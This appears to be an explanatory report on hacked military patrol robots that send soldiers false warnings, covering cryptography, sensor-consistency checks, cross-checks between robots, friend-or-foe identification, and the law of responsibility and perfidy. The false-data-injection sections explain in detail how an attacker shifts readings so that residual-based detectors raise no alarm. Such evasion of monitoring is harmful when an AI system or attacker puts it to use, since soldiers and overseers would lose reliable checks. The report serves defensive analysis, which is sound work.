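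The new standards might not last 15 years either. Otto reports that in the same week Anthropic published a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method doesn't break either standard in practice and is unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement, but Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. So an army should probably care more about whether a technician can replace a robot's algorithm than about which one it uses today.

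### Cost, batteries, lost links and slow repairs

Each of these measures has a drawback for the patrol. An ML-DSA signature at the strength that US national security systems require is 4,627 bytes long, while a comparable older signature is 96 bytes. Over a slow field radio that carries 16,000 bits a second, the new signature takes 2.3 seconds to send and the old one takes a twentieth of a second, when a soldier may have only three seconds to decide.

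A message authentication code avoids the delay. It is a short tag, typically 32 bytes or less, that the robot and the tablet both calculate from a shared secret. But anyone who holds the secret can make valid tags, so an enemy who captures one tablet could send warnings that appear to come from the robot. The platoon would need a different secret for each pair of devices and a quick way to cancel the secrets stored on a lost device.

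The calculations use little electricity compared with the motors. Isolation can use more if it requires a second computer. One that draws 10 watts uses 100 watt-hours in ten hours, about as much as a large laptop battery holds. Memory is also limited on small robots, and the machine that Santoso and Finn tested had one gigabyte. If better security hardware added a hypothetical $500 to the price of each of the 50,000 ground robots that Ukraine wanted for 2026, the total would be $25 million. An army that expects to lose a supply robot within weeks may reasonably spend that money on more robots, but the choice is harder to defend for a robot that reports enemy positions to soldiers.

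Checks that need a distant server fail when radio links are lost. When the enemy captures a robot, the army has to revoke the robot's key on every tablet, and a tablet without a radio link won't get the update. The usual remedy is a certificate that expires. If certificates last 24 hours, a captured robot can go on sending believable warnings for up to a day. If they last one hour, tablets will reject the captured robot's warnings sooner, but they will also reject warnings from the platoon's own robot whenever jamming keeps it from renewing its certificate in time. The tablets could still show warnings from a robot with an expired certificate and mark them as unverified, but soldiers under jamming would see that mark so often that they would probably stop noticing it.

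Repairs are slow too. If 40 offline robots each need half an hour with a technician, fixing one flaw takes 20 hours of work, spread across all the robots' locations. A bad update could also disable every robot of a model at once, so a careful army updates a few first and waits before updating more. If it updates a tenth of them each week, the last ones keep the flaw for ten weeks. During that time, an enemy who gets hold of the update can compare it with the old version and identify the flaw.

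## Checking a warning before anyone fires

If an attacker controls the robot that has just marked the man at the gate as hostile, the man's comrade can discover that the warning is false only from evidence the attacker can't change. A check is therefore worth little if it depends on the same sensors, software or radio as the robot.

### Readings that should agree

A common automatic check compares sensor readings with one another. Software combines all the readings into one estimate, then works out what each sensor should have measured if that estimate is right. Engineers call the difference between the actual and predicted reading the residual. Large residuals suggest that something is wrong.

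Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a man as 100, 101 and 99 metres. The estimate is their average, 100, and the residuals, the differences between each reading and the average, are 0, 1 and −1. If an attacker changes the first reading to 60, the average falls to about 87 and the residuals become −27, 14 and 12, far too large for ordinary measurement error. But if the attacker subtracts 40 from all three, the readings are 60, 61 and 59, the average is 60, and the residuals are again 0, 1 and −1. The test does not detect the change, although the man appears 40 metres closer than he is.

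Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Grid operators estimate the state of the network, *x*, from a list of meter readings, *z*. A matrix *H* converts any state into the readings it should produce. If the estimate is *x̂*, the residuals are *z* − *Hx̂*, and the test raises an alarm when they are too large overall. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings:

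(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The false data cancels out, so the residuals are the same as before. In the distance example, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is −40.

The attacker has to know *H* and control every meter that the change would affect, but that may be only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to control only ten to falsify one chosen quantity. A robot's estimate of where one man is standing may depend on two or three sensors.

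Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that an attacker may not need to know the exact *H*, because he can infer enough from past measurements and the general laws of electricity. They also show that a more sophisticated detector won't solve the problem if it still tests only whether the readings fit together. Robots are vulnerable too. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) notes that false satellite signals can pull a ground vehicle's estimated path away from its real one before anyone detects the attack.

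An attacker who controls only two of the three distance sensors can't avoid an alarm, but he may still get his false readings accepted. If he changes those two readings to 60 and 61 while the third sensor correctly reads 99, the average is about 73 and the residuals are −13, −12 and 26. The correct sensor therefore has the largest residual. A traditional remedy in power grids is to discard the reading with the largest residual and repeat the test. Here, that would leave only the two false readings, which agree with each other.

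Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that software is guaranteed to recover the true state only if the attacker has corrupted fewer than half of the sensors. Three sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, and five can tolerate two. If four sensors read 100, 100, 60 and 60, software can't tell which pair is right, and more readings over time don't raise the limit. This requirement is less strict than the one for Byzantine agreement because one trusted computer receives all the readings directly.

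The sensors also have to be redundant for the fact being checked. False readings from *q* sensors can be corrected only if any change in the true state would affect more than 2*q* sensors. Falsifying ten meters out of 1,122 can therefore be enough to deceive a grid operator, and a robot with eight cameras has no protection against a false report from the only one that faces the gate.

Wei Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that software can sometimes find the right answer even when more than half of the sensors give false readings. The method calculates an answer from each of many small groups of sensors and looks for one that recurs. Liu concludes that attackers would find it very hard to stop this from working. But a false answer would also recur if an attacker wrote the same false distance into most of the sensors, which someone who controls the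 robot's main computer could easily do.

Engineers can also keep changing how the readings relate to the true state, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) finds that this defence limits the error an attacker can add before the residuals reveal it. The defence requires that the attacker cannot observe the changes, but an attacker with full control of a robot probably could.

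### A view from another robot

A second robot's view is usually better evidence than data from another sensor on the first robot, because it passes through a different computer. But if the second robot reports nobody at the marked spot, a wall may be blocking its view.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, check robots' reports by working out what each robot should have been able to see. Their software traces a lidar's laser beams to map which areas they reach and which are hidden. If robot A reports a man at a spot in robot B's clear view and B reports nobody, the software lowers its trust that the man is there. It also keeps a trust score for each robot, and a robot whose reports often conflict with the others' has less influence on the shared map. If a hedge hides the spot from B, B's failure to report the man doesn't count against A.

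In simulated street scenes, the method identified compromised machines with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the error the attacks had added to the shared map. The simulated attacker held valid cryptographic keys, as someone who had hacked a robot would. However, the method relies on a central computer that no attacker controls, and some of the sensors were mounted high above the street, with a much better view than a platoon behind a hedge would have.

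If a platoon has only two robots, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. An enemy can exploit this. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes attacks that use an object made to look different to one vehicle than to the others, so that a check for disagreements blames an honest vehicle and ignores its data. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) uses a pattern that might help, in which attackers tend to falsify nearby objects that affect a vehicle's next decision, while ordinary errors are more common far away. By that reasoning, a disagreement about a man 30 metres from a robot is more suspicious than one about a man 300 metres away.

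The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends making cross-checks between machines a core requirement. But these checks mostly test whether an object exists and where it is, so a second robot that detects an armed man at the gate will seem to confirm a warning that falsely labels him a threat.

### Friendly positions and identification queries

The best evidence that someone is a friend comes from equipment they carry. A friendly-position display maps the satellite positions sent by soldiers' devices. An identification query works like the aircraft IFF in the Tornado case, but a soldier aims it at one target. If the rifle sends the query itself, the reply doesn't pass through the robot, so an attacker who controls the robot can't alter it.

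Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested both aids at a Canadian defence laboratory. In a modified video game, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint and tried to shoot only the enemies among figures who passed one at a time. They played once without help, once with a rifle light that turned blue when they queried a friend, and once with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Each aid reduced the share of friends they shot at by about 8 percentage points, judging by the published statistics. The volunteers also shot more of the enemies with each aid, and neither aid was clearly better.

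In the second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, the map ran 10 seconds late in two of the four rounds. Participants still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but the share of friends they shot at rose by roughly 18 percentage points. Telling them about the delay made no noticeable difference. A late map may be worse than no map, since this increase was more than twice the reduction the map had produced in the first experiment.

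If the map lags by 10 seconds, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 14 metres from his marker, at a spot where the map shows no friend. An attacker who delays or deletes the marker could cause the same error. Even without an attacker, Bryant and Smith wrote, real tracking systems typically lagged by several minutes. The game was a crude imitation of combat, so these effects may be larger or smaller on a patrol.

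An identification query avoids this delay, but silence is ambiguous, as it was with the aid in Kogler's tests. Suppose a soldier queries 50 comrades, 30 civilians and 20 enemies, and one in ten of the comrades' transponders doesn't work. He gets no answer from 5 comrades, all 30 civilians and all 20 enemies, so only 20 of the 55 people who don't answer (36%) are enemies. An answer is much stronger evidence, because an enemy can't produce the right code without a stolen key or a captured device. A soldier should therefore trust an answer over the robot's warning, but shouldn't treat silence as confirming the warning.

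Bryant and Smith describe a system that lets vehicles exchange an encrypted query and reply in less than a second, at distances of up to 5.5 kilometres. They wrote that the technology was not yet ready for individual soldiers, and that cost, size and weight had held back ground systems in general. A query also needs a clear line to the target, so a hedge that hides a comrade from view may also block the signal.

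The soldier's own sight is independent of the robot, at least until he reads the warning. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, an earlier experiment with a similar game, Bryant and Smith (2009) made some visible differences between friends and enemies unreliable. This changed how many enemies the participants shot but not how many friends. When friends looked unusual, participants became much more reluctant to shoot.

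That is encouraging, but the misleading cues in the game came from the figures' looks and behaviour, not from a machine's advice. People tend to follow such advice when they can't see well. A platoon could keep its second opinion independent by asking another soldier to describe the man at the gate before telling that soldier what the robot reported.

### What a second source costs

Suppose the tablet shows a warning only if a second source agrees with the robot. As in the earlier Bayes example, the robot flags 95% of real threats and 5% of harmless people, which are invented rates. The second source confirms 80% of real threats and 5% of harmless people, and the two sources make their errors independently. The tablet then shows a warning for 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of real threats and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmless people.

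If an attacker makes the robot warn about every harmless person, the second source still rejects 95% of those warnings. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that one person in five is hostile.

| Rule for showing a warning | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working robot alone | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| Working robot and second source agree | 76% | 0.25% | 99% |
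| Hacked robot alone | 95% | 100% | 19% |
| Hacked robot and second source agree | 76% | 5% | 79% |

With the second source, warnings from a badly hacked robot are almost as likely to be correct as those from a working robot alone. But the platoon would get no warning about 48 of 200 enemies, compared with 10 if it relied on the robot alone. An army that expects many ambushes and few hacks could reasonably decide not to use the second source.

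The tablet can avoid much of this problem by marking unconfirmed warnings instead of hiding them. With a working robot, soldiers would still be warned of 190 of the 200 enemies, 152 with confirmation and 38 without. Whether this keeps comrades safe depends on how soldiers respond to unconfirmed warnings.

The 5% rate also understates how often the second source would be wrong under attack. It is an average over all harmless people, most of whom may look nothing like a soldier, and the attacker can choose a case in which the second source is likely to be wrong. For example, a second heat camera might label half of all armed comrades as hostile, and would then confirm half of the false warnings about them. If the second source is a robot of the same model and the attacker has hacked that too, it could confirm all of them.

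### Displays that show where a warning came from

A display can help soldiers judge a warning by showing its source, its age and how reliable such warnings usually are. The tablet might show "armed person, robot camera only, 12 seconds ago" instead of a plain red symbol. This shows the soldier what the camera detected without labelling the person as friend or enemy.

*Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) tested displays that showed a target's identity and the reliability of the aid that identified it. In simulated combat, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the two in one symbol than when it showed them separately.

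Bryant and Smith's delay experiment suggests that a written note about the age of a friendly marker might not help. The tablet could instead circle the marker and widen the circle as the data gets older. After 10 seconds without an update, the circle for a walking man would have a radius of 14 metres, and the soldier could see that a figure inside it might be his comrade.

A warning's reliability is harder to show accurately than its source or age, because the manufacturer's figure no longer applies once an attacker controls the robot. An attacker who controls the tablet can falsify the source and age too. Even a genuine reliability estimate may make soldiers less cautious, as the test by Gardony and colleagues suggested.

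### Training and rules for firing

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, recommend preparing a team before its mission. Leaders would survey how much each person trusts the robot, teach the team where the robot may fail, and agree on when people should take more control from it. The advice is mainly for jobs such as search and rescue, and Webb and Hunt acknowledge that a team assembled in an emergency may not have time for all of it.

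Soldiers' preparation could include deliberately false warnings. In an exercise with 20 warnings, instructors might make four false, including two that identify a comrade as an enemy, and tell the soldiers afterwards which ones were false. The score should count both the friends they fired at and the real enemies they ignored, because a platoon scored only on friendly fire could get a perfect score by ignoring the robot.

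The exercise also has to teach soldiers what to do when they doubt a warning. An army could make it a rule that a robot's warning is a reason to take cover, look or ask, but is never enough on its own to justify firing.

Firing on a false warning is a much worse mistake than taking cover on one. If 83% of warnings are correct, then over 100 warnings a soldier who always takes cover does so needlessly 17 times, while one who always fires shoots at 17 harmless people. Before firing, a soldier should have some evidence that didn't come through the robot, such as incoming shots, a uniform he recognises, or a radio call confirming that no friend is near.

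In the earlier event tree, the risk of a death from a well-timed false warning is 9%. It would fall to 4.5% if the rule and the other checks halved the chance that nothing stops the shot.

A soldier who believes that someone is aiming at him may still fire in self-defence, even if he has been trained to check the warning first. An enemy could also exploit that rule by sending false warnings just to keep the platoon behind a wall. This would delay the patrol, but each false warning would give the soldiers another chance to notice the hack.

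### Tests with known answers

An army can also test the robot itself instead of waiting for a suspicious warning. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a system that gives bait tasks to every member of a human-machine team. These look like ordinary work, but the command centre already knows the answers. A ground robot might have to photograph an object the defenders planted, an AI program might receive a fake detection, and a human analyst might get a picture that others have already checked.

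The system gives each member (a robot, an AI or an analyst) a trust score, which falls when the member disagrees with the others. A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. If the member fails the task, the system reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

Wan and colleagues tested DASH only in simulation. Attacks succeeded 30% of the time against ground robots, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. Under the heaviest attack, a team using DASH completed 60%, 70% or 80% of its missions, because the paper gives different figures in different places. A team with no defences completed fewer than 10%.

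It is more informative to compare DASH with a team that had the same defences but no bait tasks. When the simulation made every member easier to hack, that team succeeded in about 60% of missions, compared with more than 80% for DASH. Even with DASH, attackers controlled about 65% of the ground robots in those conditions. Wan and colleagues put DASH's running costs at 20% to 30% above those of the alternatives.

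The simulated missions involved finding and classifying objects, and nobody had to decide whether to shoot. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. It has no category for people, although humans were among the objects the robots were supposed to find.

The trust score would also be slow to reveal a patient attacker. Under the published formula, a robot with no record would have to disagree with its teammates roughly two dozen times in a row before its score fell below 0.3. One false warning after 99 correct reports would barely change the score.

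A platoon could instead run a similar test at a fixed time, before each patrol. One soldier could walk past the robot while another checked that the tablet marked the first as a friend. This would catch a broken robot or a crude hack, but an attacker waiting for a particular night could let the robot pass the test until then.

### Checks for a soldier with three seconds

The most serious practical objection to checking warnings is that soldiers may not have time. A soldier with three seconds to decide can't compare two robots' views, call for a radio check and read the age of a marker, and a real enemy may shoot first if he tries.

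However, much of the work can happen before contact. Before leaving, the platoon can run attestation, do the walk-past test, and check that every transponder responds. Soldiers can agree who watches which sector and practise what to do when a warning arrives. During the patrol, computers can continuously compare sensor readings and robots' views, so the result is ready when the red symbol appears. An identification query adds less than a second. Only looking and talking take much of the soldier's time.

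The robot's warnings are also most useful when soldiers have some time to check them. If it reports a man 200 metres away who hasn't fired, they can often get behind cover and spend ten seconds finding out who he is. Once they are under fire, they have independent evidence of an enemy and depend less on the robot.

The hardest case is an armed figure who appears close by at dusk, marked as hostile, before anyone has fired. The soldier may have time for only one transponder query, and if the figure is a comrade, his transponder may be broken. The soldier then has to rely on what he already knows. If a comrade had said over the radio that he was going to the gate, the soldier would have a reason to hold his fire that didn't come from the robot or the tablet.

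## Who is responsible when a deceived soldier kills a comrade

Suppose the soldier fires at the figure marked as hostile and kills the comrade who went to check the gate. An investigation would probably start with the soldier, because he pulled the trigger. Walker-Munro and Assaad, drawing on the philosopher Andreas Matthias, say that to be blamed for an act, a person must have known the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and been free to choose it.

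A hacked robot undermines all three conditions, though not equally. The soldier lacks the most important fact, because he thinks his comrade is an enemy. He still has alternatives, such as taking cover, but the display can make them look unreasonable. Walker-Munro and Assaad ask whether a machine that presents only one acceptable option has in effect already made the decision. The soldier's freedom to choose depends mostly on the situation, and they note that people have less of it in a combat zone than in an office. A hacker can reduce it further by sending the warning when the soldier has to act at once.

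### A chain of responsibility borrowed from road freight

A tired lorry driver may crash because of a delivery schedule that somebody else wrote. Australia's heavy-vehicle law therefore gives a safety duty to everyone who influences the journey, including the people who schedule and load the lorry. After an accident, investigators check whether any of them failed to take a reasonably practicable precaution. Whether a precaution was reasonably practicable depends on its availability, its suitability, and its cost compared with the risk. Penalties range from fines to prison.

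Walker-Munro and Assaad want to apply the same system to human-machine teams. Several people can be fully responsible for one death, so proving that the maker was careless doesn't clear the army. The table pairs duties from their proposal with hypothetical failures on the patrol.

| Link in the chain | Duty in the proposal | Failure that could lead to the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Examine whether each function should be automated | The software labels people "hostile" on weak evidence |
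| Maker | Test parts to industry standard or better | The robot obeys anyone who can reach its Wi-Fi |
| Tester | Test in all intended environments, and turn unfixed problems into mandatory warnings | Nobody tests the robot against an attacker |
| Buyer | Write the intended use and environment into the contract | The contract never mentions enemy hackers |
| Army unit | Run its own tests, and let only competent people operate the robot | Soldiers never practise with false warnings |
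| Soldier | Follow the instructions and training | He skips an identification query he had time to make |

The proposal mentions information security only once, among the duties for deployment abroad. A security flaw may be years old by the time a robot is deployed. Designers and makers would need an explicit security duty too, since an army can't easily add a missing login check in the field.

The chain's main advantage is that it places duties on people who have time to meet them. British judges considered a similar argument in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), which Walker-Munro and Assaad cite. Some of the claims concerned a British tank that fired on another British tank in Iraq in 2003. The claimants said the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects it from negligence claims over decisions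 in battle. A majority of the Supreme Court let the claims proceed because that immunity doesn't automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent.

American law would be a bigger obstacle. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* decision, soldiers generally can't sue the federal government for injuries arising from their service. The Court's 1988 *Boyle* decision protects a contractor from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Congress would probably have to change the law before a bereaved family could seek damages from everyone in the chain of responsibility.

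Makers would also keep a "state of the art" defence, which excuses a defect that reasonably practicable testing could not have found at the time. A missing login check wouldn't qualify. An obscure flaw in network software might have qualified in 2022, but AI tools that can find dozens of flaws within days make that defence harder to accept. Walker-Munro and Assaad admit that their proposal does little about trade secrets, military secrecy and AI that nobody can explain in court. Tamper-resistant logs could help investigators find where the failure occurred, if the army gives them access.

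### Whether the soldier should have checked

Walker-Munro and Assaad write that when a programming error produces misleading data, the human is still liable "for not verifying the information using another technique or system". Their example is a fighter pilot who bombs a target without looking at it first.

A soldier who seems to be under attack may have no time to check a warning and no second source to check it against, and riflemen aren't the only ones with this problem. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a hearing in Washington in September.

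Their own standard resolves much of this difficulty because it requires only reasonably practicable precautions, and a check that nobody could complete in time isn't one. The claim is sound for a soldier behind a wall who has ten seconds and a working query device, but too harsh for one who faces a raised rifle and whose only evidence is the robot's warning. In that case, investigators should ask why the army sent him out without a second source of information. Punishing soldiers for failing to make impossible checks would lead some of them to hesitate when a warning was true.

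The criminal law doctrine of mistake of fact covers a person who misunderstands the situation he is in. In England, *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983) established that a court judges a claim of self-defence on the facts as the defendant honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was unreasonable. However, a jury is less likely to accept an unreasonable belief as honest, and the force must be reasonable for the situation the defendant imagined. US military law is stricter. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, an honest mistake is enough if it concerns something the prosecution must prove the accused knew or specifically intended, but for most other offences the mistake must also be reasonable. Self-defence also requires reasonable grounds for fearing death or serious injury.

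A soldier would have a good defence under either rule if he fired because he believed a warning from a well-tested robot. If four in five of its warnings had been right and his officers had told him to trust it, his belief would be reasonable as well as honest. The difference between the rules matters more if the robot had marked a comrade as an enemy that morning and he ignored it. An American court-martial could find his later mistake unreasonable. An English court might accept that he honestly believed the warning, but he could still face a service charge of performing his duty negligently.

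In April 2002, the US F-16 pilot Harry Schmidt made a comparable mistake when he bombed Canadian soldiers on a night exercise near Kandahar, killing four. He had taken their gunfire for an attack and said he acted in self-defence. The US Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges, but in 2004 a general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him. A controller had told Schmidt to hold fire, and he could have flown away, whereas a soldier deceived by a robot on patrol may have no warning to wait and no way to leave.

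### Whether the false warning is a lawful trick

The enemy who sent the warning may have done nothing unlawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war, which are tricks meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly, such as "camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation". The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. A standard example is pretending to surrender to shoot the captors.

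A false report that a comrade is hostile doesn't fit the definition of perfidy in Additional Protocol I, because it makes the soldier think he may shoot, not that he must hold his fire. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the older Hague Regulations of 1907 also permit ruses and forbid killing "treacherously".

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of cyber law by an international group of experts, lists false orders that appear to come from the enemy's own commander as a lawful ruse, along with the use of enemy codes and passwords. These tricks exploit much the same trust as a false warning from a hacked robot, which weighs against the argument that turning a soldier's trusted teammate against him is treacherous in the ordinary sense.

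A different label could make the hack unlawful. If the attacker marks his own approaching fighters as civilians, the platoon holds its fire, and the fighters kill somebody, that is probably perfidy, because the platoon believed the law protected the fighters. Marking them as members of the platoon would probably not be perfidy, since soldiers hold fire on their comrades out of loyalty and under orders, not because the law of armed conflict protects them. Article 39 separately forbids wearing the enemy's uniform during an attack.

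Most of the Tallinn experts thought an attacker could commit perfidy by betraying a machine's confidence. Their example was malware that gets into an enemy commander's pacemaker by posing as a message from a legitimate medical source. Others thought perfidy requires a deceived human. The dispute doesn't affect the patrol, because a soldier reads the warning, but it would matter for a robot that decides by itself whether to fire.

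If the false warning is a lawful ruse, an enemy service member who sent it generally has combatant immunity, so the victim's country can't prosecute him for murder if it captures him. A civilian hacker usually has no such immunity.

### When the intended victim is protected

A trick is not a lawful ruse if it breaks another rule of armed conflict. Article 51 of the protocol forbids targeting civilians, so an enemy may not label a farmer hostile to get him shot. The enemy also may not label the platoon's medic hostile, because it may not attack medical personnel who are doing only medical work.

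In a June letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries have a motive to cause a friendly-fire or civilian death by manipulating weapons, because such a death could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights.

A hacker who intended the farmer's death would have a weak defence if he argued that he only sent a message and that a soldier chose to shoot. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and a message isn't violent in itself, but the Tallinn experts count a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, even indirectly. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. Proving what the hacker intended could still be hard.

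If a hacker aims at soldiers but expects civilians to die too, he must weigh that harm against the military advantage. A false warning in a crowded market might be unlawful for that reason.

### What the rules require before the patrol

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

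The directive requires designers to include anti-tamper protection and cybersecurity, and AI in these weapons must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Its glossary, included in AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, lists enemy cyber-attacks, decoys and infiltration of suppliers among the causes of a "failure". Testers must check repeatedly that a weapon can survive cyber-attacks, and operators' training must cover what an enemy might do to the system.

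These duties apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse such categories. The semi-autonomous category includes weapons that point out possible targets to their operators, so it probably covers an armed patrol robot. The category fits less well when the soldier fires his own rifle in response to the robot's warning.

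The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the same robot with its gun removed. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review in which three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy doesn't require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. Such a requirement wouldn't have saved the man at the gate, because a human decided to fire.

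Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers equipment that only informs soldiers. The US directive also requires legal reviews, including when the Pentagon modifies a weapon. Even a full review might overlook the patrol scenario, because reviewers look for unlawful uses, and shooting a comrade by mistake generally doesn't violate the law of armed conflict.

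The UN talks focus on weapons that select and engage targets themselves. In 2019 the participating governments agreed on guiding principles, including that countries developing such weapons should consider protection against hacking and data spoofing. Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group has since replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, so a treaty with that definition wouldn't cover a robot that only warns a rifleman.

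| Rule | Deals with hacking? | Armed robot that warns | Unarmed robot that warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive: design and testing | Yes | Probably covered | Not covered |
| US directive: senior approval | Yes | Not covered if an operator selects its targets | Not covered |
| Article 36 legal review | Not by name | Covered as a weapon | Disputed |
| UN principles and 2025 draft | Yes, in the 2019 principles | Not covered if it only warns | Not covered |
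| White House memorandum | Yes | Covered if it uses AI | Covered if it uses AI |

The White House memorandum has the widest scope because it applies to AI throughout US national security work, armed or not. It says that no adversary should be able to modify, without the government's knowledge, an AI system that troops depend on. Later guidance has to turn this broad aim into tests that a robot can pass or fail. The memorandum also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could shorten the testing.

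CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the updated directive treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right. But its formal definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover software that only warns a soldier who then decides to fire. Gallego comes closer to the patrol scenario in his letter, where he asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, including those that leave the final decision to a human.
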